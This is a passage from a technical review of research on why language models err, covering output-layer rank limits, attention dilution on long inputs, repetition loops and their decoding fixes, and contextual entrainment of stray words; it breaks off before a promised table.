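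The theorem cannot account for all of this gap, since it would allow an interior word nearly half of the probability. Interior words also tend to have short output vectors, as infrequent words often do, so the models may have learned them badly. In the stronger of the two architectures, the average peak for interior words rose from 0.4 percent at 50 dimensions to 40 percent at 200. Demeter and colleagues also tested the 100-dimensional version of that architecture with the counting model mixed in wherever an interior word was likely. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. It fell from 646 to 307 on interior words in the test text, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 over all words.

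Larger models appear to avoid this extreme form of the problem. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, devised an exact test of whether any final vector would rank a given token first. In all seven language models they examined, including GPT-2, every token could rank first. Thirteen of 143 translation models had tokens that could not, but nearly all of these were noise or rare word fragments. With random output weights and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, they expected every token to be able to rank first once there were more than about 30 dimensions. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that every token could also rank first in two more transformers.

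A model can still misjudge probabilities even if every token is able to rank first. This matters when a program generates text by drawing each token at random according to its probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold most of the probability and discards the "unreliable tail". Finlayson and colleagues set out to explain why such cut-offs work. Suppose the model never gives a token less than $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability $p_i$. Since the probabilities add up to one, the model's probability for token $i$ satisfies

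$$\hat p_i = 1-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat p_j \;\le\; 1-e^{-\delta}(1-p_i)$$

An impossible token has a true probability of $p_i=0$, and the model can give it a probability of at most $1-e^{-\delta}$. If the model underestimates no token by more than 1 percent of its true probability, any token it gives a probability above 1 percent is a possible continuation.

This proof doesn't depend on where the underestimates come from, so it would also hold for a model with a wide output layer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the narrow layer is one source of these underestimates. They also suggest that cut-offs hide its effects, which would explain why developers have managed without wider layers.

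Their more specific evidence comes from a sampling method that uses the output weights. In the three-token example, a cut-off cannot remove the impossible token after the second text without also removing a possible one, because the impossible token has 34 percent and the possible one only 26. The new method rejects a token if some plausible set of true probabilities would give it zero and still lead the model to the same output. Suppose no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's. The probabilities 40, 0 and 60 percent then qualify, so the method rejects the middle token. It keeps the other two because, if either had a true probability of zero, the middle token would need 100 percent, which exceeds that limit.

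With strict cut-offs, this method made text from all four sizes of GPT-2 more similar to human text, by 1.8 to 2.8 points on a scale where the models scored 85 to 92. Using more of the information in the output weights raised the score further, which supports the view that the narrow layer caused some of the bad tokens. The gains were small, though. Human judges preferred the new method by 48 percent to 47 under a strict cut-off and by 43 percent to 38 under a looser one. No method was consistently best when each ran at its best setting.

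### Attention over long inputs

An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens so far. If every match score lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, the weight on any one of $T$ tokens is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+(T-1)\,e^{-2\sigma}}$$

When the largest possible difference between two attention scores is 8, a single token can get at most 97 percent of the attention in a text of 100 tokens, 85 percent in one of 512 and 23 percent in one of 10,000. This decrease is harmless if the other tokens contribute nothing relevant, but it causes problems when they carry competing information.

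*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studied the problem with a simple task. Each string is a series of "write", "ignore" and "read" instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The digit after "read" must repeat the digit after the most recent "write", so the right answer after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read" is 0.

A head could find the latest write by giving a bonus to writes and a smaller bonus to recent tokens, but the two bonuses conflict. Suppose a write gets 8 points and each step closer to the current position adds a fixed amount. If the latest write may be 500 tokens back, that amount must stay below 0.016, or the current token will outscore the write. Two writes that are two tokens apart then differ by at most 0.032 points, so the head blends their digits almost equally. *TRA* (2025) proposes this sort of conflict, between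 what a token is and where it appears, as the reason transformers fail on longer inputs. Larger scores would make the head favor the latest write more strongly. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can do the task perfectly at any given length, using weights that grow with the length.

The researchers trained transformers on strings of 512 tokens in which 80 percent of the instructions were "ignore". The main model had six layers and 19 million parameters. Nearly all the trained models made no errors on new strings of the same kind. The researchers also tested them on sparse strings, with 98 percent "ignore", and on dense strings, with 10 percent. The transformers made scattered errors on both, over about 350,000 reads for each. Error rates varied widely between models that differed only in their random starting point, and even between stages of a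 single training run.

An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, made no errors in any of 100 runs. It had 133,000 parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the transformers, and trained on a twentieth as many examples as they did. This result counts against the view that compression causes the errors, because the LSTM had to compress the whole past into its memory, while the transformers had access to every earlier token. Changing the size of the transformer also had no consistent effect on the errors.

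Over more than 10,000 training runs, Liu and colleagues tried many remedies.

| Change to the transformer | Effect on errors |
| --- | --- |
| Training on sparse and dense strings too | Largest reduction by far; no errors at all in 6 of 25 runs |
| More training on the original kind of string | Fewer errors on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| Randomly blanking half of the token encodings during training | About a hundredfold reduction on sparse strings |
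| Penalty for spreading attention widely | About a tenfold reduction |
| Fixed rather than learned position codes | Fewer errors on dense strings, no clear gain on sparse ones |

The penalty sharpened attention, but sharp attention can still fall on the wrong token. One single-head model, trained on strings of 500 tokens, attended to the latest write early in a string of 834, but its attention then drifted to recent tokens that carried no information about that write. This observation comes close to locating the cause of an error, though only in a very small model. The six-layer models divided the computation among many heads, and some gave the right answer while attending more to a wrong token than to the right one. Liu and colleagues offer several candidate mechanisms for these larger models but do not settle on one.

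Later results suggest that the method of encoding positions matters a great deal. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that models with ALiBi, which biases attention towards recent tokens, solved both the sparse and the dense versions almost perfectly. Models with RoPE, another common method, did poorly on strings eight times as long as those in training.

Liu and colleagues also wrote the task as English stories in which Alice switches a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. In 2023, models of up to 20 billion parameters could follow these stories, but they became less accurate as the stories got longer. The researchers suspect that similar lapses inside language models cause some of the statements they make that contradict a prompt, but did not test this.

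### Errors that a better-trained model would avoid

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, distinguish two ways in which a model can be poor. Its whole family may be unable to represent the right answers, or the family may be able to while this particular member fits badly. To measure the first, they use each member's probabilities to classify responses as valid or invalid, by checking whether they exceed some threshold. The smallest share of mistakes that any member can achieve is $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$. For questions with $C$ options, one of them correct, the share of wrong answers from any member is at least

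$$2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$$

Their example is a model that uses only the previous two words. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them identically. Here $C$ is 2 and $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is one half, so the error rate is at least one half regardless of training. An example of the other kind may be DeepSeek-V3, which answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The related model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts reliably.

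Whether an error is avoidable therefore depends on how broadly one defines the family. With three tokens and a one-entry final vector, any choice of distinct weights puts one token's weight between the other two. An error is therefore unavoidable for this family, although training determines which token it affects. Adding a second entry to the vector makes the error avoidable. Flip-flop errors on strings of 512 tokens are also avoidable, since some transformers of the same design made none after training on better data.

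A proof that some errors must occur does not show that the observed errors have that cause. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) finds that transformers with ordinary attention and fixed numerical precision cannot locate the most recent write, and suggests that this explains the flip-flop failures. But that limit applies to strings of unlimited length. The strings in the main experiments all had 512 tokens, a length at which a solution exists. *PaTH Attention* (2025) avoids the limit by letting precision grow with length, and proves that two layers of a modified attention mechanism then solve the task almost perfectly.

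Errors can also have causes that don't involve a limit on representation. Kalai and colleagues list false statements in the training data, prompts unlike anything in it, and facts such as birthdays that follow no pattern and may appear only once. Attributing a particular error to a limit therefore requires a test that could rule the limit out, such as the check by Grivas and colleagues. When GPT-2 ranks the wrong word first, the check shows that a different final vector would have ranked the right word first, so the error arose in the layers before the output layer.

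## Repetition loops

In a repetition loop, a model writes the same or nearly the same text over and over, often until it reaches a length limit. The main suspected cause is the induction head, which promotes whatever followed the current token's earlier occurrence. It works the same way whether the earlier text came from the user or from the model, so it can lead the model to copy its own last sentence. Other explanations attribute loops to the training data, to the way a program picks tokens, or to questions that the model cannot answer.

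### How copying could sustain a loop

Suppose a model describing kitchen sinks has written "It is durable and easy to clean" and later begins another sentence with "It is".

1. The induction head makes "durable" more likely, and then each later word of the sentence in turn.
2. If the model writes the whole sentence again, the text contains two copies. The next time a sentence begins with "It is", two places match, so the head gives "durable" more attention in total.
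3. The word becomes more probable, which makes a third copy more likely, and that copy would supply a third match.

If each of $n$ matching tokens scores $s$ higher than each of $T$ other tokens, the head's total attention to the matches is

$$A(n)=\frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s}+T}$$

This example assumes a score difference of 4, 200 other tokens, and a head that adds 10 to a word's logit at full attention. It also assumes that "durable" would have a probability of 1 percent without the head. The values below ignore the few other words that each copy adds.

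| Earlier copies | Attention to the matches | Added to the logit | Probability of "durable" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 5.2 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 91% |

After one copy the model will probably write something else, and after eight it will probably continue the loop. The growth slows because attention cannot exceed 1.

Real models show a curve of this shape. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) fed sentences repeated up to 200 times to 11 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The log-odds of the next repeated token rose steeply over the first few repeats, then kept rising slowly in most models. After 200 repeats, the chance of deviating from the repeated text at a typical token ranged from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 66 million across models.

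Any mechanism that responds to repeated text could produce such a curve. Removing the earlier copies is a more direct test. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that some attention heads concentrate on a narrow stretch at the end of the text during a loop. They wrote a program that detects a loop as it forms and deletes the repeated stretch from the stored values that attention reads, while keeping the start of the prompt and a thinned-out sample of the rest. On prompts designed to cause loops, this reduced the share of runs that looped by more than 90 percentage points. The loops therefore depended on access to the recent copies. But the deletion hides those copies from every head, so the result does not show whether induction heads in particular are responsible.

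The copying account explains how a loop continues better than how it starts. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave the open research models called Pythia the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token. The output began to loop in 82 percent of cases. For each loop, they built a second prompt that contained only the repeated phrase, written twice, and led to the same output.

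In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, two attention heads favoured the next word of the cycle after both kinds of prompt. After ordinary text, however, these heads reached full strength only at the second repetition. Before that, the model had given the repeated words a high probability, with many heads each contributing a little. When the prompt was just the phrase, the model began with low confidence, most heads contributed almost nothing, and a few worked against the repetition. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can begin through another mechanism and then also trigger the copying mechanism once the text contains two copies. They estimated which token each head's output favoured and did not switch the heads off, so their results show which heads are active in a loop but not which are necessary for it.

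### Switching off the suspected parts

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) searched the feed-forward layers of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters for neurons linked to repetition: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and the Japanese LLM-jp-3-1.8B. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and ranked its neurons by how much their activity rose from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after. Setting the top neurons to zero from the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. It barely reduced the models' general ability to predict text.

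Making the same neurons more active caused loops in texts that had none. Doing this to random neurons also caused many loops, but fewer. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then began to copy text from before the change, so the neurons seem to promote copying in general rather than particular words. Most loops continued without these neurons, so they cannot be the whole cause.

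Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, compared repetition neurons with induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They also switched off 250 neurons at a time and measured how much worse the model became at telling patterned items such as XHXH from random ones after ten labelled examples.

| Part switched off | Effect on loops | Change in share of patterned items recognised |
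| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 3 percent of induction heads | Sharp drop | −53 to −77 points |
| Repetition neurons in late layers | Up to 40 percent fewer | −38 to −68 points |
| Repetition neurons in middle layers | Fewer | −2 to −7 points |

Part of the loss reflects a change of bias, because without the induction heads the model recognised more of the random items and so had become more inclined to answer that there was no pattern. The loss of ability still seems real, because switching off the late neurons also lowered translation quality by 4 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with at most about one point for the middle neurons. The middle-layer result matters most for the copying account, because no edit could reduce loops and spare useful copying if both relied on exactly the same parts.

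How the heads and neurons work together is less clear. Doan and colleagues think that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which enforce it. Switching off both did more damage than switching off either alone, with losses above 90 percent on three of five tasks. This could happen if the heads and neurons work in parallel, but also if they form a chain and the remaining heads still pass something on to the neurons. Their positions don't settle the question either. Hiraoka and Inui found that repetition neurons and induction heads cluster in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but saw no strong match in Pythia or Llama.

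The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a more specific theory, "induction head toxicity", which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to this theory, loops begin when induction heads dominate the logits and suppress the contributions of other heads. In the calculation above, the rest of the model contributes log-odds of about −4.6 for "durable" regardless of the number of copies, and the induction head outweighs it from the fourth copy on. If the theory is right, scaling the induction heads down should reduce looping while preserving more of their usefulness than removing them would.

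Two results from Doan and colleagues complicate this explanation. Switching off random heads also reduced loops to some extent, and switching off more than the top 3 percent of induction heads brought loops back. Fewer induction heads should mean less dominance, so the theory does not predict the rebound. The rebound may reflect general damage, since switching off more heads also led to broken output in the pattern tests.

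### Permanent edits to Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed the weights of four Gemma 4 models. They recorded a looping run from each model, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the repeated token, and then tested edits on complete answers. In the 26B model, they edited experts, which are alternative feed-forward blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token. When they tested the chosen edits on 384 new runs, loops fell from 46 to 12.

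| Model | Edit | Loops in 96 new runs | Fewer loops than with any of five random edits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 6 → 1 | Only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 of 430,080 neurons silenced | 18 → 2 | Yes |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 experts silenced | 9 → 6 | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons silenced, about 0.08 percent | 13 → 3 | With reasoning on; too few loops to tell with it off |

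The E4B result is strong evidence that the looping is located in specific neurons, since editing three neurons made a large difference and editing random sets of three did not. It is uncertain how far this result generalizes, because all the loops in the new runs came from reworded versions of the prompts that the researchers had used to choose the edits. Two new prompts, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, caused no loops before or after editing.

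A single neuron did not reliably control looping. Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops from the 128 development runs, but on new runs it reduced loops only from 6 to 4, ending five and starting three. Silencing the three neurons that contributed most to the loops had left four loops, in which the model settled on different constellations, so other neurons could evidently sustain the same failure. A reversed neuron pushes against repetition, so it can stop a loop without removing the cause.

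The neuron rankings used to choose the edits were also unstable. Across different loops from the same prompt, the 100 most important neurons overlapped by only about 10 percent in E4B and 21 percent in 31B. The researchers therefore treat the rankings as a source of candidates and don't claim to have found a general loop circuit. The edits caused no statistically detectable losses on standard benchmarks, but the edited E2B wrote less complete lists, and coverage fell from 80 to 70 percent.

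### One set of features for wanted and unwanted repetition

The clearest support for the claim that loops come from treating separate cases alike is work on the Qwen models. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. They compared the same token at its first and last occurrence in a loop and selected the features whose activity had grown most. In Qwen3-8B, strengthening these features caused loops in normal answers, and weakening them made loops rarer.

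The researchers had expected harmless repetition to involve different features. But the same features were highly active when a user asked the model to repeat a request, and when the model restated the options of a multiple-choice question. This is consistent with the model using one mechanism for both loops and harmless repetition. It does not show that sharing a mechanism saves capacity, and the model may have other features that distinguish the two.

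Deng and colleagues' next step counts against a strong version of the compression claim. Suppressing the features in training might have damaged useful repetition, so they used the features to create bad examples instead. During reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, they strengthened the features in one answer of each group so that it would probably loop and receive a poor reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced loops only modestly, because models rarely produced any during training. The new method reduced loops to a very low level in models of three sizes.

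These models had no more parameters than before, so most of their loops had not been an unavoidable result of limited capacity. The models had lacked training that penalised loops. The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that training settles on a shared mechanism because it uses little capacity and its rare failures go unpenalised. As side effects, scores on multilingual maths problems rose by 2 to 6 points and scores on following instructions fell by 1 to 2. None of the benchmarks tested whether the models could still repeat text when asked, so they may have lost some of that ability.

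### The case for training data

The main rival explanation is that models repeat because their training text does. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) traces its development. Fu and colleagues derived a version of it in 2021 from the statistics of word pairs. They attributed repetition to words with high inflow, which is the sum of a word's probabilities after every possible preceding word. Many different words can lead to a high-inflow word, so text tends to return to it. Since inflow is a property of the language, they concluded that the language causes repetition.

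In 2023, Li and colleagues divided five datasets into portions by how repetitive the text was and trained GPT-2 models on them. Repetition in the training text correlated strongly with repetition in the output. To show that the link was causal, they blocked some of the attention to repeated words during training. They also challenged the inflow theory. Merging high-inflow word pairs reduces repetition, but merging only the repetitive pairs among them worked just as well, while merging an equally large random selection did not.

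Li and colleagues make a strong case because they changed the supposed cause and trained models under the new conditions, while studies of heads and neurons usually alter a finished model. Their account also explains why models learn to repeat, which a list of neurons does not. On this view, heads and neurons are merely how a model stores what it learned from repetitive text.

Research on how induction heads form supports the link between training data and mechanism. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small two-layer models on a billion tokens each and varied how many passages contained a repeated word pair. The best head matched earlier text more strongly as the share of these passages increased. No induction heads formed at 30 percent, the lowest share they tried. In further experiments with artificial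 data, whether induction heads formed also depended on how reliably the second word of a pair followed the first. The amount of text per training step significantly affected when the heads appeared, but model size did not.

However, not all repetition in the training data strengthens copying. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that models that overfitted to repeated data became worse at copying, and that their induction heads deteriorated disproportionately. In one two-layer model, a head that stored skip-trigrams seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. The two findings concern different kinds of repetition. Copying helps a model predict a phrase that recurs within a passage, but the model can memorise data that recurs across training. If induction heads drive loops, training repeatedly on the same data could make this kind of loop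 rarer.

### What a comparison of 17 models adds

Data cannot be the only factor if models with the same training data behave differently. Vera Zúñiga looked for such differences in 17 existing models. He started each model from 96 different pairs of random tokens. At each step, he added the model's most probable next token and dropped the oldest one. He then counted how many starts ended in one token that the model repeated forever.

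Several of the models were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. In Pythia-160m, 43 percent of starts ended in a token that repeated forever, compared with 5 percent in the similarly sized GPT-Neo-125m. The difference held across sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and from 125 million to 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. In six of these seven models, the most common endpoint was a line break. Pythia models kept repeating it, while GPT-Neo models went on to produce other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the data determines which token the text tends to reach, and that something in the weights determines whether it stays there.

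He also found little support for the inflow theory. The endpoint had higher inflow than most words of similar frequency in only 1 of the 13 models he could compare. The models tended to end on common words, which agrees with Li and colleagues.

Vera Zúñiga acknowledges several limits of his comparison. It is observational, so it cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data. The model families also differed in tokenizer, training schedule and other choices, any of which might explain the contrast. Among the families trained on the Pile that he could test, only one ended in fixed tokens this often. The results also depend heavily on the two-token window. With 16 tokens of context, four of six models no longer ended in fixed tokens at all, and adding nine tokens of prompt could change how a model behaved. He did not measure loops in normal output. A two-token window also leaves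 an induction head almost nothing to match, so the comparison provides almost no evidence for or against the copying account.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Copying helps a model predict training text that contains repeated phrases, so training produces components that copy. These components then sustain a loop when the model's output contains something to copy. Blocking attention to repeated words, as Li and colleagues did, may have worked by weakening such components. The accounts differ on whether the data alone determines how often a model loops. Li and colleagues acknowledged that architecture and size may contribute and that nobody had measured by how much. A direct test would be to train models on text with different amounts of repetition, then switch off their induction heads and see whether the difference in looping disappears. No published study appears to have done this.

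### How the decoding method closes the exit

A language model only supplies probabilities, and a separate program chooses the tokens. This choice affects whether a loop can end. If $q_{j,l}$ is the probability that the program picks token $l$ of copy $j$, then a loop of $L$ tokens that has already produced $k$ copies survives at least $m$ more with probability

$$\prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{j,l}$$

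Chen and Wang note that this can be computed exactly, because the text is known in advance as long as the loop continues. Sampling from all possible tokens always leaves some chance of escape, but nucleus sampling can remove it. With a cut-off of 0.9, a token with a probability of at least 90 percent is the only choice. Once this holds for every token of the repeated phrase, the loop has locked. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 repeats for half of the ordinary sentences to reach that point.

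A loop can also run past any practical length limit without locking. If each token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 99.9 percent, the loop will continue for about 100 more copies, or 1,000 tokens, on average. Chen and Wang tested this with 360 runs per model on tasks with structured output, such as tables and lists. The program divides the logits by the temperature shown in the table, so values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely.

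| Way of choosing tokens | Qwen3-4B: loops that reached the limit | Llama-3.1-8B: loops that reached the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no cut-off | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 24 | 0 |

Removing the cut-off helped less than raising the temperature. But the higher temperature also introduced errors, and the share of Llama's answers containing at least 90 percent of the requested items fell from 53 to 23 percent.

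Many programs penalise repetition instead, by lowering the logits of tokens that the text already contains. A fixed penalty only delays locking. Subtracting 3 from these logits raises the probability at which a loop locks from 90 to 99.45 percent, and the typical token's probability passed that level within 200 repeats in all 11 models. A popular method called DRY uses a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the repeated sequence. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so loops made of short lines never build up a large penalty. In tests on six models, 199 loops persisted despite DRY, and none contained more than seven tokens in a row without one of these marks.

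Penalties also suppress repetition that the user needs. DRY lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points because derivations reuse the same expressions. It also cut the success rate on requests for verbatim repetition from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a strong penalty of another kind ruined code from Gemma 4 E4B in 22 of 30 attempts, as the model replaced a valid command it had already used with an invented one. Chen and Wang replaced DRY's length-based penalty with one based on how often the same continuation had already occurred. This kept maths accuracy at its normal level and left only 1 of 1,800 structured runs looping to the limit, but it restored only about half of the lost copying ability.

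This work is a strong baseline for explanations based on internal parts to improve on. Chen and Wang used only output probabilities, with no knowledge of heads or neurons, to calculate how long a loop would last and to stop nearly all the loops in their tests. However, their method takes the loop as given and does not predict which prompts will start one.

### Loops as a response to being stuck

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, have their own kind of loop. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) assembled 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long exact calculations, logical paradoxes and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 percent of them and Claude Opus 4.1, in reasoning mode, on 5 percent. No model looped on more than 10 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition.

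Loops of repeated digits were common in all types of open model, but loops of whole statements occurred mainly in reasoning models. Statement loops affected 4 to 45 percent of runs in open reasoning models and at most 3 percent in models without reasoning training. Before a statement loop, the model typically got stuck. It wrote unusually many sentences beginning with words such as "But" or "Wait", and rephrased the same ideas before repeating itself exactly. Once the repetition began, attention shifted further towards the most recent tokens. These loops therefore continue much as the copying account describes, but they start with a problem that the model could not solve.

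Mahaut and Franzon cite a similar proposal by Ivgi and colleagues (2024), that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain, for example because they lack a fact. Smaller models tend to repeat themselves, while larger and more extensively trained models tend to invent answers. This uncertainty is compatible with the probabilities close to 1 found inside a loop, because a model can lack the answer to a question and still strongly favour the next word of a sentence it has already written three times.

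The edited Gemma 4 models give the fallback view some support. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer answers, the 26B and 31B models often stopped repeating exact phrases but spent thousands of tokens correcting themselves about a single fact, such as an episode title, which the researchers call doom looping. They saw something similar after training Qwen3.5-4B to prefer continuations that avoid loops. In a test set of 400, 181 answers had looped before the training. None of those looped afterward, but 113 still ran to the length limit without reaching an answer.

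Findings conflict on whether smaller models loop more, as they might if limited capacity caused repetition. Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and looping, and took this as a sign that limited capacity is not the cause. Xu and colleagues found that smaller models fell into loops sooner and more often. Even a clear advantage for larger models would not establish that capacity is the cause, because they also store more facts and less often lack a good continuation.

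Duan and colleagues also tried to predict statement loops from the model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier to tell looping from normal reasoning, applied it to each sentence, and raised an alarm when scores stayed high. Across eight models, this caught 64 to 76 percent of loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 percent of normal runs.

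The test sets contained roughly as many looping runs as normal ones, which makes these figures look better than they would in ordinary use. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell into statement loops on about 6 percent of a broad set of exam questions. If the detector's error rates for that model stayed the same, 1,000 such questions would produce about 46 correct alarms and 263 false ones. Duan and colleagues also reported no comparison with a behavioural test, such as a program that counts words like "But" and "Wait" in the output. Such a program might predict the loops as well, since a surge of those words precedes them.

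## Copying words that do not belong

A repetition loop depends on earlier text that resembles the current text. Language models also assign a token a higher probability merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt, even if the text around it doesn't match and the token is irrelevant to the question. Niu and colleagues named this tendency contextual entrainment. Induction heads alone cannot explain it, because it occurs even when a prompt opens with the single word "Promotion" and there is no earlier phrase for them to match.

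### How far a stray word moves the answer

Niu and colleagues built their prompts from a collection of simple facts, such as the capitals of countries and the colours of fruit. They put a sentence or a single word before a question and compared the logits with those for the question alone. The examples below show text added before the question "What color are mangoes on the inside?" The figures are averages for Llama-3.1-8B over all types of fact.

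| Added text | Probability of the distracting word | Change in its logit | Change in the right answer's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Related: "On the inside, bananas are white." | 0.5% → 3% | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| Irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 0.008% → 0.25% | +4.9 | −1.2 |
| Random: "Promotion" | 0.03% → 0.35% | +4.0 | −1.2 |

GPT-2 XL and three other Llama models showed the same effect. False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones, so "bananas are green" raised "green" more than "bananas are white" raised "white". The question was about mangoes, so the false sentence did not contradict the right answer.

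A rise in a wrong word's probability is usually much too small to cause an error. After a related sentence, the right answer's logit was still 4.5 higher on average than the distracting word's, making the right answer about 85 times as probable. For the inside colour of fruit, the gap was only 1.0, so a small further shift could change the answer. Related sentences also raised the average probability of the right answer from 39 to 47 percent. For example, without any context, Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence about Russian in Russia, it favoured "Spanish".

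### Finding the heads and switching them off

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on/off switch and let gradient descent choose the settings. For each type of fact, the search minimised

$$\ell(\text{distracting word})-\ell(\text{right answer})+\text{share of heads switched off}$$

where $\ell$ is a logit. Because it adjusts all the switches together, the search can find heads that matter only in combination. For capital cities it switched off 36 heads, with this result on new prompts:

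| | Lead of the right answer, no context | Lead with distracting context | Rank of the distracting word, no context | Rank with distracting context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All heads on | 10.8 | 7.7 | 1,757 | 38 |
| 36 heads off | 11.6 | 13.2 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With the heads off, the context no longer raised the distracting word's logit above its normal level, so the extra probability depended on these heads. But the right capital had an average rank of 1.00 even with all heads on, so there were almost no errors to correct. Turning the heads off also gave the right answer a bigger lead than it had without any context. The search favors anything that widens this lead, so some of the 36 heads may do something other than copying.

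For other types of fact, the search switched off between 30 and 110 heads. Niu and colleagues tested performance on other tasks with the capital-city heads off. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by 3 points or less when a right answer anywhere in the top three tokens counted. The average score on ten subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, fell from 56.3 to 55.5 percent. Some losses were larger when only the top token counted. For example, accuracy in naming a landmark's country fell from 72 to 54.5 percent. Niu and colleagues consider this stricter measure unreliable because some questions, such as the colour of apples, have several good answers. This objection applies less to landmarks, since most stand in one country.

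### Separate heads for each relation, or shared ones?

The search found a different set of heads for each type of fact, or relation, so Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. Their other results weaken this conclusion. When they ran the search five times on capital cities alone, any two runs shared only 32 to 55 percent of the heads that either had selected. This is far above the 3 to 5 percent expected by chance, but since the sets vary this much within one relation, differences between relations are weak evidence of different mechanisms. Switching off the capital-city heads also widened the right answer's lead in all 14 other relations.

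Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested the question directly on 19 relations in four families, again in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts put a true statement about one subject before a question about another. They ranked heads by searching on one relation, one family or all 19 relations, then switched off the top 80. A score of 1 means switching off these heads restored the whole lead lost to the distracting statement.

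| Heads switched off | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Top 80 from all relations together | 1.46 |
| Top 80 from the tested relation | 1.40 |
| Top 80 from its family | 1.31 |
| Top 80 from its family, excluding the 80 shared heads | 0.96 |
| 80 heads that single-relation searches rarely selected | 0.08 |

Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. Heads found on one relation still worked best on that relation, and slightly better on others in its family than on unrelated ones. This evidence favours a shared core with additions that depend on the relation. But the core isn't compact. Switching off only the top 20 shared heads scored 0.21, and a family's remaining heads could undo nearly all the damage without the core. Scores above 1 show that these heads, like those of Niu and colleagues, do more than carry the distracting word.

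### Whether the heads account for wrong answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement from single words to whole sentences. Across 26 models from seven families, a sentence in the prompt became more probable as a continuation, even when it was false. In six models, they also searched for the heads responsible, using a method that stopped pushing the model once it preferred its normal answer to the copied sentence. Switching off the heads found for each relation removed almost the entire effect. Switching off only the heads shared by at least half of the relations, 2 to 4 percent of all heads, roughly halved the effect. Switching off random sets of the same size barely changed it.

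Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely, so their results include actual errors. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 79 percent of questions correctly without context. Its accuracy was 45 percent after a true sentence about another subject and 22 percent after a false sentence about the subject of the question. The accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions fell less, from 79 percent without context to 73 percent after the true sentence and 55 percent after the false one.

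Removing the copying effect restored little of this accuracy. The table gives averages over the six models when the context is a true sentence about another subject.

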